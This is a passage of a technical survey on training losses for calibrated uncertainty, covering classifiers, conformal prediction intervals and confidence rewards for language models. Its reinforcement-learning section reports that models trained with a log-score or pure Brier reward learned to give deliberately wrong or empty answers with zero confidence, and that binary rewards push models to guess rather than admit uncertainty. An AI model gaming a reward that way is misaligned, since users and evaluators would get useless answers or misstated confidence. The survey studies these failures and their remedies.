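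On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet had a better joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks combined. That makes it a much smaller replacement for an ensemble, but its uncertainty estimates on new inputs still depend on the random network that someone chose.

### Two labels for the same input

The most direct remedy is to collect more than one outcome for each input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that forecasts from X-rays a 50% chance that a doctor will recommend a cast. Every such scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the network can't tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases. With two independent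 opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. Their network predicts both labels under the ordinary log loss, with the second forecast allowed to depend on the first label. If it already knows the true probabilities, seeing one label tells it nothing about the other. The estimated squared gap between its forecast and the true probability of a label $y$ is

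$$V = p(y)\,\big(p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big),$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the forecast for $y$ after another person has also answered $y$. Suppose the network gives a cast 50%, and 90% once it has seen one doctor recommend it. Then $V$ is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so its forecasts on such scans are typically off by 45 percentage points. If the forecast stayed at 50%, $V$ would be zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the average squared gap whenever the forecasts for pairs are calibrated, even if the network fits the data poorly.

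They tested this on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each photograph, giving a close estimate of the true distribution of labels. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of the squared gap with the actual value, summed over classes.

| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
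|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Trained on pairs, with a Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was the same on both versions, although its actual error nearly tripled. Training on pairs gave much better estimates with little or no drop in accuracy. All the methods were trained on both labels, but the others treated them as separate examples, so the improvement comes from using the pairing. The evidential result probably makes the approach as a whole look worse than it is. The test used the original 2018 method, which classified only 88.5% of images correctly, compared with 93% to 95% for the rest, so much of its error lay in the predictions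 themselves.

Ahdritz and colleagues show that $k$ labels per input determine the first $k$ moments of the second-order distribution (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on), and that two labels are enough to separate noise from ignorance under the Brier score. When the labels are quantities, half the average squared difference between two outcomes for the same input estimates the noise variance, which DEUP needs to subtract. The outcomes must be independent, though. If the two doctors confer, the noise estimate will be too low, and the remaining noise will be mistaken for something the network failed to learn.

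Many outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or an evening's electricity demand, occur only once. Demand in the next hour can't serve as a second outcome, because it isn't an independent draw under the same conditions. The guarantee for pairs is also an average over inputs like those in training, so it doesn't extend to an unprecedented heat wave. Caution in that case has to come from a prior or from the distance to past cases.

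## Do losses that treat right and wrong answers differently make confidence honest?

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts. Some losses reward high confidence on correct predictions and low confidence on wrong ones. These losses can help identify a network's likely mistakes, but many are not proper, so the confidence may no longer match the probability that the prediction is correct.

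### Why cross-entropy can still produce overconfidence

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the log score applied to classes and is therefore strictly proper. Even so, *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2024) says it tends to make networks overconfident.

The likely cause is memorization. Once a large network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by raising its confidence. Going from 90% to 99% confidence cuts the loss per training image from 0.105 to 0.010. On new images, cross-entropy penalizes this overconfidence. If the network is right on only 80% of similar new images, 99% confidence gives an expected loss of 0.93 on them, compared with 0.50 for 80% confidence.

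### Adding entropy or calibration error

Shamsi, Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-aware Loss Function for Training Neural Networks with Calibrated Predictions*, proposed adding an uncertainty term to cross-entropy. They run a network with dropout several times and average its forecasts. Their first loss adds the entropy of the averaged forecast, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Their second loss adds the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct predictions across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

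They tested both on small artificial datasets. On one, where the two classes form interlocking half-moons, the entropy term lowered the average entropy of correct predictions from 0.110 to 0.069 over 100 runs. For wrong predictions it hardly changed, from 0.468 to 0.470, and accuracy stayed at 98.3%. The wider gap, which Shamsi and colleagues see as an improvement, comes almost entirely from greater certainty on correct predictions.

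The entropy term also makes the loss improper. Suppose an event happens with frequency $q$ and the network forecasts $p$. The expected loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)\;-\;p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$q = p - p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| True frequency | Forecast with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 76% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 98% |

When the true frequency is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has a loss of 1.22, while a forecast of 90% has a loss of only 1.09. The entropy term therefore pushes confidence up, as memorization does.

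Shamsi and colleagues nevertheless report lower calibration error on their artificial data. Averaging over dropout may have made the forecasts too cautious on such easy problems, so that a push towards certainty happened to help. Mendes and colleagues tried the same loss on four image datasets and got higher calibration error than with plain cross-entropy on all four.

The calibration term is safer in principle. With many predictions in each group, honest forecasts have a calibration error near zero, so adding the term doesn't change the best forecast. But with only one prediction in a group, the calibration error is the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome, 0 or 1. This is the improper loss from the rain example, and adding it to cross-entropy raises the best forecast for a 70% event to 77%. Large groups don't solve the problem of memorized data, because a confidence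 of 100% is perfectly calibrated on training images that the network always gets right.

### One loss for correct predictions and another for wrong ones

Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training (EUAT) starts with a network trained on cross-entropy and repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on the training set and separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones.
2. Draw a random sample of the correct examples, equal in number to the wrong ones.
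3. Train on both in equal numbers, using cross-entropy plus entropy for the correct examples and cross-entropy minus entropy for the wrong ones.

The table compares EUAT with cross-entropy (CE) alone and with Shamsi and colleagues' entropy loss. Ranking measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Ranking: CE | CE + entropy | EUAT | Calibration error: CE | CE + entropy | EUAT |
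|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.812 | 0.786 | 0.878 | 0.224 | 0.382 | 0.223 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.774 | 0.740 | 0.891 | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.921 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| House numbers | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.927 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.011 |

EUAT also ranked errors better than an ensemble of five networks on all four datasets. Some of these large gains may have little to do with the loss. On ImageNet, EUAT reduced the share of wrong predictions from 51.3% to 43.9%, which is surprising for a method aimed at uncertainty. Mendes and colleagues cut the learning rate a thousandfold before the EUAT phase and mention no such cut for the other methods. Lowering the learning rate late in training often improves accuracy by itself, so continuing with plain cross-entropy at the lower rate would have been a fairer comparison.

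The calibration figures should also be read with some caution, since isotonic regression, a standard method for correcting calibration, increased the calibration error on three of the four datasets. This may be because Mendes and colleagues appear to calculate confidence from the entropy rather than from the probability of the predicted class.

EUAT isn't proper. Suppose the predicted class is right on 70% of inputs of a certain kind. If training used all the examples, the entropy terms would add up to $0.7-0.3=0.4$ times the entropy, and the best confidence would be 79%. If all inputs were of this kind, the sampling in step 2 would make half the examples in each batch misclassified ones. The entropy terms would then cancel, and cross-entropy would be lowest at 50%. In practice, EUAT's confidence probably depends on when training stops. The low learning rate limits how far the confidence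 can move, and Mendes and colleagues use validation data to choose the best stage of training.

Mendes and colleagues' test on a two-class problem shows the effect. The network had to decide whether an image shows a cat. They reversed its most uncertain predictions and measured the error again, which fell from 15.2% to 13.9% with EUAT but rose from 15.2% to 22.1% with cross-entropy. They count this as a success for EUAT, and it does show that the uncertainty helps to find mistakes. But the error could only fall if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. With two classes, the predicted class always has a stated probability of at least 50%, so the stated probabilities for those predictions were too high.

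### Ranking mistakes is a different aim from stating probabilities

A network can correctly rank its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong and still misstate its confidence. Suppose it states 99% confidence on inputs where it is right 80% of the time, and 95% where it is right 60% of the time. Someone who can check only some of the predictions would be right to start with the 95% group, but should not believe either number. A network that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to check.

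*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* explains that a classifier with 80% accuracy that can decline to answer could in theory answer exactly the 80% of inputs it gets right and make no mistakes. How close it gets depends on how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so a correction that raises or lowers confidence without changing that ranking can't help.

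Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides the network's outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With more than two classes, it can slightly change how examples rank by confidence. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 63%, 18.5% and 18.5%, and another has 51%, 49% and almost 0%. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 48% and about 50%, so the second now ranks higher. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Ensembles narrowed this gap the most.

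Adding entropy to cross-entropy mainly distorts the probabilities. In the table of best forecasts above, a higher true frequency always gives a higher forecast, so an ideal network with two classes would keep the same ranking, and a user could recover the true frequencies from the formula. In real networks, however, the entropy loss also lowered the ranking score on all four image datasets.

EUAT is better suited to choosing which predictions a person should check. Anyone who wants to use its confidence as a probability should recalibrate it on data the network has not used. Plain cross-entropy works for both uses in principle, and is the safer choice when a decision depends on the probability.

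### Why language models guess

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, using cross-entropy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. We can multiply the probabilities of all texts that the model rates above a certain threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. At a factor of 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor is equal in size to the gap between the model's total probability for these texts and their true frequency. If there is a gap, some other factor would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

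This kind of calibration doesn't prevent false statements. If the training text contains no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and almost any date it generates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealized case with arbitrary facts, that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can still avoid such errors by declining to answer.

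Later training often discourages this. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a wild guess is better than admitting uncertainty. Most tests of language models also favor guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

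The same reward also affects how likely the model is to choose each answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first is right 70% of the time. A model that chooses it with probability $p$ earns $0.3+0.4p$ on average. This is 1 minus the expected absolute error in the rain example, so the best $p$ is again 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that this kind of training will produce overconfidence.

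It also describes a reward that avoids the problem, $c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the chosen answer $a$ is correct and 0 if not, and $p_a$ is the model's probability of choosing it. Averaged over the model's choices, the standard training update is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a \;=\; \sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the slope with respect to the model's weights. This is half the update that would lower the Brier score. When the correct answer is known, training directly on a proper score has the same optimum without the noise from sampling. Reinforcement learning is more useful when one sees only the result of the chosen action. If a system routes a message to one department, for example, the outcome shows whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been.

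### Paying for "I don't know"

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer scores $t$, a number stated in the question. A model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above $t$. The incentive is the same if declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2).

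The 2026 paper uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how much scoring matters. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong on more than three quarters, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. o4-mini was still slightly more accurate, but GPT-5-mini became more accurate when the questions stated how answers would be scored.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model generated two answers and declined to respond if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so the models would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers.

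A single value of $t$ teaches a model only whether its chance of success is above or below that value. Suppose instead that $t$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is

$$\int_0^q c\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt \;=\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[c-(q-c)^2\right].$$

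The expression in square brackets is a reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

### A Brier penalty on stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models on exactly that reward. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

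$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right] \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

With the Brier penalty, the best confidence for any given answer is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions, and both from another third. They tested the models on similar questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other sets of questions about facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

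| Method | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate error predictor | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
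| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.67 | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved the stated confidence while barely reducing accuracy. On the other tasks, its calibration error of 0.21 was still large, but less than half the 0.46 under the correctness reward. The third row again shows that ranking and calibration are different. The average probability of the words in the answer best identified wrong answers on the main task, but it was far too high as a probability of being correct.

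Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the model trained on correctness the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the main task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty still had an error of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis. Skipping it also cut the model's average output from 249 to 113 tokens (words or parts of words).

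The advantage over a separate error predictor is less consistent. After training on mathematics problems, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, but the error predictor ranked mistakes better (0.78 compared with 0.67). However, the predictor requires a second model of the same size. The penalty's benefit also varied between base models. On the main task, it cut the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. All these models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the largest ones.

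A possible drawback of this reward is that a model that has learned to state low confidence on hard questions gains little by solving them. A correct answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, so at a stated confidence of 5% the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward. Accuracy hardly suffered in these experiments, but a larger bonus for correctness would be a simple precaution.

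### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score looks harmless, since both are strictly proper. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

An answer with an even chance of being correct scores $0.5-0.693=-0.193$ on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0. The model therefore scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer unless its best real answer has more than about a 65% chance of being correct.

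Damani and colleagues derive the general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for a correct and a wrong answer stated with confidence $p$, and let $\lambda$ be the bonus for a correct answer. Under a proper score, the expected reward for honest confidence has the slope

$$\lambda - \left[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\right].$$

A more accurate answer never scores worse if this slope is never negative. For the Brier score, the difference in brackets is $1-2p$, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. A larger bonus still makes the problem rare. With a bonus of 5, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than the best real answer only when the real answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that the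 guarantee covers only a particular class of proper scoring rules.

To test whether models would exploit this, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game. Each of five options had an unknown probability, and the model saw up to five past draws before predicting the next. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, with zero confidence. Under the log penalty, the model soon gave this answer almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. Under the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02.

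On the main task, the log penalty did not cause this collapse, but accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower than with the Brier penalty. The guessing game's instructions explicitly offered the useless answer, whereas a model answering ordinary questions would have to discover the trick during training.

Rewarding calibration alone is riskier. If the reward is the Brier penalty with no bonus for correctness, honest confidence has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. An answer that is certainly wrong therefore gets the same expected reward as one that is certainly right. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model on this reward, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They avoided this by applying the reward only to the part of the output that analyses and states the confidence.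 Accuracy was then 62.0% and calibration error 0.08.

They also tried a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", which corresponds to a single confidence threshold of 50%. Accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with the Brier penalty, but the calibration error was 0.31. One would expect this when the reward depends only on whether confidence is above or below 50%.

### Newer rewards

Later work still combines correctness with a Brier penalty but changes other parts of the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, before it reaches an answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which rewards favour both accuracy and honest confidence when the bonus for a correct answer can depend on the stated confidence.

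The same paper points out that two other rewards from 2026 are not proper. Ma and colleagues penalize the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. If that measure came from a single answer, the best confidence would be 0% or 100%, as in the rain example. Averaging over many attempts at the same question should reduce this problem, because the target is then close to the true probability.

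Luo and colleagues reward a model for keeping its error rate low as it answers more questions, starting with those where its confidence is highest. This may be a good objective for deciding which answers to withhold, but it depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change the reward.

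## How can two losses be compared fairly?

Comparisons of training losses are often misleading because the chosen measure favours one of the losses, a bad forecast can score well on it, or the difference in results is smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Each loss wins on its own measure

For the earlier demand forecast with rare large errors, the log score and the CRPS led to two different Gaussians. Here is how each does on both scores, where lower is better:

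| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted with the log score (71 MW) | 5.68 | 32.6 MW |
| Fitted with the CRPS (51 MW) | 5.81 | 31.7 MW |

If a paper reported only one of these scores, the result would mostly reflect its choice of training loss. Real networks don't always follow this pattern. The tabular networks, for example, often did best on a score other than the one used to tune them. It is therefore safer to report several proper scores, including at least one that none of the networks were trained on. If the user knows how much harm errors cause, that harm is the most useful measure.

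### Shorter intervals that help nobody

Many papers judge intervals by their coverage and average width. The counterexample to the CWC showed that an uninformative forecast can score best on these two measures, and *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Suppose 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of them, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Both are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4, so Bob scores better.

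Min and colleagues applied Bob's trick to ordinary intervals on ten datasets with a 90% target, after deliberately biasing the predictors by adding a constant to the outcomes. The average width fell on nine of the datasets, by up to 5%, with almost no change in coverage. With an unbiased predictor and Gaussian errors, the trick makes intervals wider. These results are more a reason to be careful with average width as a measure than evidence that published methods use such tricks.

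One proposed check is interval stability, the variance of an interval's width when the same method runs repeatedly on the same input. This detects Bob's use of chance, but it misses a forecaster who always gives a single value in volatile hours, because that forecaster's interval doesn't change between runs. A proper score penalizes both. For example, under the pinball loss for the 60% quantile, Alice's upper bound scores better than Bob's because hers, four years, is the true quantile.

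### Fifty runs of the same experiment

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured how far a single training run can mislead. They used six regression datasets, two of them computer-generated, and nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. At each size they trained each method 50 times, with a new random training set each time, and tested it on the same held-out data. They then compared the CRPS of single runs with the average over all 50. These are the results for one network trained on the Gaussian NLL, at the training size where single runs misled most:

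| Dataset | Training examples | Typical error of one run | Chance that one run is within 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Bike (bicycle rentals) | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Tetouan (electricity use) | 20 | 77.3% | 0% |
| Kin8nm (a robot arm) | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |

The typical error is the standard deviation between runs divided by their mean, so readers can check it against the paper's other figures. The figures agree for Tetouan and Kin8nm, but for Seoul Bike the reported mean of 0.95 and standard deviation of 0.48 imply an error of about 51%, not 93.6%. Even at 51%, readers could learn little about the method from a single run.

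Ensembles of five such networks varied about as much on Seoul Bike and Tetouan. Networks that used dropout varied much less, by at most 18% on these three datasets. More data did not always help the NLL network: on Kin8nm its average CRPS rose from 0.62 with 100 examples to 0.83 with 500, then fell to 0.27 with 1,000. With 2,000 examples, the variation between runs fell to about 5% or less on all three datasets. The networks were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

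Switching to β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ made the variation shrink steadily as the training set grew, while training four times as long or picking the best of ten runs did not. This suggests that the instability arises partly because the NLL tends to give little weight to examples that the network fits badly.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the variance between runs indicates where single runs mislead. The rank correlation was at least 0.97 for the CRPS, 0.80 to 0.99 for the interval score, 0.45 to 0.85 for the log score and −0.16 to 0.85 for coverage. They conclude that the CRPS and the interval score are the better diagnostics. But for the CRPS the correlation is high almost by definition, since the error is calculated from the variance. The log score can also average close to zero, where a percentage error means little, so its weaker correlation doesn't make it a worse score for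 comparing networks.

Even a variation of 5% is large compared with many published improvements. If a network is trained five times with each of two losses, the difference between the average results has a standard error of $5\% \times \sqrt{2/5} = 3.2\%$, so a gap of less than about 6% could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of 2% would take around 50 runs with each loss. Using the same data splits for both losses reduces the number of runs needed, because a difficult split then worsens both results.

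### Correcting intervals after training

Adjusting a trained network's predicted distributions can correct some of the errors caused by its loss, without retraining. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) compared networks trained on the log score and the CRPS, with five runs per dataset. The best-calibrated forecasts usually came from networks that were trained on the log score and then had their distributions adjusted.

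For intervals, the standard correction is split conformal prediction. The version in the section on similar past cases rescales the widths. Another version moves the bounds:

1. Set some examples aside and train the network on the rest.
2. For each held-out example, measure how far the outcome lies outside its interval. If it lies inside, use minus the distance to the nearest bound.
3. Sort these $n$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
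4. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that score, or inwards if it is negative.

Suppose the target is 80% and the scores on nine held-out evenings, in MW, are −41, −30, −26, −17, −9, −4, 6, 15 and 38. Only six of the nine outcomes fell inside their intervals. Since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, the correction is the eighth smallest score, 15 MW. It widens an interval from 1,310 to 1,490 MW into one from 1,295 to 1,505 MW.

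To see why this works, add tomorrow evening as a tenth case. If the ten evenings are exchangeable, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine is 8 in 10. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the interval contains } y) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit requires that no two scores are equal.

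This guarantee holds on average over both held-out sets and new cases. With any one set of nine evenings, the true coverage typically differs from 80% by 12 percentage points. With 1,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, it differs by about one point. Even then, coverage is not guaranteed for any particular input.

### Ten datasets before and after

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) tested interval methods with and without conformal correction on ten datasets, with a 90% coverage target and 50 random splits per dataset. The table shows coverage before correction and average width after correction for three of the datasets. Widths are in standard deviations of the outcome.

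| Method | School tests: coverage before | Width after | Crime rates: coverage before | Width after | Facebook comments: coverage before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, same width everywhere | – | 3.10 | – | 2.02 | – | 0.44 |
| Spread of dropout predictions | 31% | 3.10 | 55% | 1.81 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Pinball loss | 84% | 3.10 | 86% | 1.70 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Gaussian NLL with dropout | 88% | 3.05 | 93% | 1.60 | 97% | not usable |
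| Gaussian NLL, ensemble of five | 90% | 3.03 | 94% | 1.65 | 96% | not usable |

After correction, every method in the table covered 90% or 91% of outcomes. Across all ten datasets, the only result outside 89% to 91% was 86%, from a Gaussian process on one dataset.

The remaining differences are in the widths of the intervals. For school tests, the choice of loss hardly affected the width, and even an interval that ignored every input would have been only slightly wider, at about 3.24. For crime rates, the networks trained on the pinball loss or the NLL had intervals 16% to 21% narrower than the plain network's. For Facebook comments, whose numbers are extremely skewed, the pinball loss did best, while both Gaussian methods gave intervals around a hundred times too wide. Average width can mislead, as in Bob's trick, so the interval score would have been a better basis for these comparisons.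 However, a trick like that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The correction requires held-out examples, which can't be used to train the network. Dewolf and colleagues held out half the training data. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, the ensemble's intervals widened from 1.19 to 1.32, even though coverage fell from 93% to 89%. Holding out a quarter instead made intervals 7% narrower on average across their experiments, with no significant change in coverage. When they trained on all the data and calculated the correction from the same examples, coverage fell sharply for some methods, because errors on training examples are smaller than errors on new ones.

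### What is left for the loss to do

If a simple correction can repair average coverage for almost any network, good average coverage is a weak reason to choose a training loss. To be worth choosing, the loss has to make intervals wide for difficult inputs and narrow for easy ones.

How much of that pattern survives depends on the correction. Suppose half of all hours are calm, with a noise standard deviation of 10 MW, and half are volatile, with 100 MW. A network has learned the pattern but reports half the true values. One can correct its 90% intervals by moving the bounds, as above, or by multiplying the widths by a constant:

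| Correction | Calm hours | Volatile hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±8 MW, 59% coverage | ±82 MW, 59% coverage |
| Move both bounds by 46 MW | ±54 MW, 100% coverage | ±128 MW, 80% coverage |
| Double the widths | ±16 MW, 90% coverage | ±164 MW, 90% coverage |

Both corrections give 90% coverage overall, but only scaling preserves the relative sizes of the spreads the network predicted, so it can't correct errors in them. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroscedastic conformal regression*, prove that scaling gives the right coverage for every group of inputs if the predicted mean is right, the noise has the same distribution shape for every input, and the predicted spread is right up to a constant factor.

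One simulation used data whose noise grew with the mean. Intervals of constant width covered 90.5% of outcomes overall, but 95.1% where the noise was low and 85.6% where it was high. Scaling the intervals by the true standard deviation gave coverage of 90.5% and 89.8% in those two groups. Scaling them by a poor estimate, which was much too large where the noise was low, gave coverage between 88.6% and 93.1% when cases were grouped by that estimate.

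The constant-width intervals were no better than before, but they appeared to cover 90.5% in every group because the new groups mixed cases of low and high noise. Checking coverage in groups based on a network's own variance estimates can therefore hide the fault the check is meant to detect.

One can also calculate a separate correction for each group. On six real datasets, Dewolf and colleagues found that separate corrections kept coverage close to 90% in all three groups, while a single correction often left it far above or below that level. But each group needs enough held-out cases, and with real data nobody knows whether the groups reflect the true noise.

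### Testing whether widths follow difficulty

The simplest check is to group test cases by their inputs and compare coverage between groups. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases per group. At a 90% target, chance moves a group's measured coverage by about two percentage points with 200 cases and about one point with 900.

Worst-slab coverage searches for the groups instead. As *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) explains, the method sorts the cases along many random directions in the input space and looks for the stretch with the lowest coverage among those containing at least a set share of the cases. A stretch can have low coverage by chance, so the method should search one half of the test data and measure the chosen stretch's coverage on the other half. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained networks for tabular data, does this with the same two halves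 for every model.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an outcome will fall inside its interval. If coverage really is 90% for every input, no classifier can beat a constant forecast of 90% under a proper score. They call the improvement over that constant the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). In the version they recommend, the classifier only has to judge whether coverage at an input $x$ is above or below the target:

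$$\mathrm{ERT} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s(x)\,\big(Z-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big],$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if not, and $s(x)$ is 1 where the classifier expects coverage above the target and −1 where it expects less. With a perfect classifier, this is the average distance between actual and target coverage. For the calm and volatile hours above, it is 10 points after moving the bounds and zero after scaling. A weaker classifier gives a lower value, so every loss in a comparison should face the same one.

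Braun and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. They compared constant-width intervals with the true 90% intervals on 1,500 test cases.

| Measure | Constant width | True intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average distance from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap between groups of similar inputs and 90% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
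| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

Only the ERT clearly separated the faulty intervals from the perfect ones. Grouping cases with similar inputs didn't reveal the fault because seven of the eight input variables were irrelevant, and worst-slab coverage indicated a fault in the perfect intervals. Measures that group cases by interval width can't detect faults when all widths are equal.

A good ERT is not enough either. Bob's intervals would get one, because he chooses at random which cases they miss, so the inputs can't predict the misses. Braun and colleagues also found that methods with more even coverage often gave larger intervals. The interval score or the CRPS should therefore accompany the ERT, because both also penalize unnecessary width.

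### When the data shift

Once the data shift, the conformal guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the corrected intervals cover exactly 90%. If the errors grow by a fifth, coverage falls to 83%. If the forecast instead develops a bias of one standard deviation, coverage falls to 74%. Both changes can occur in electricity demand forecasts as households buy heat pumps and solar panels.

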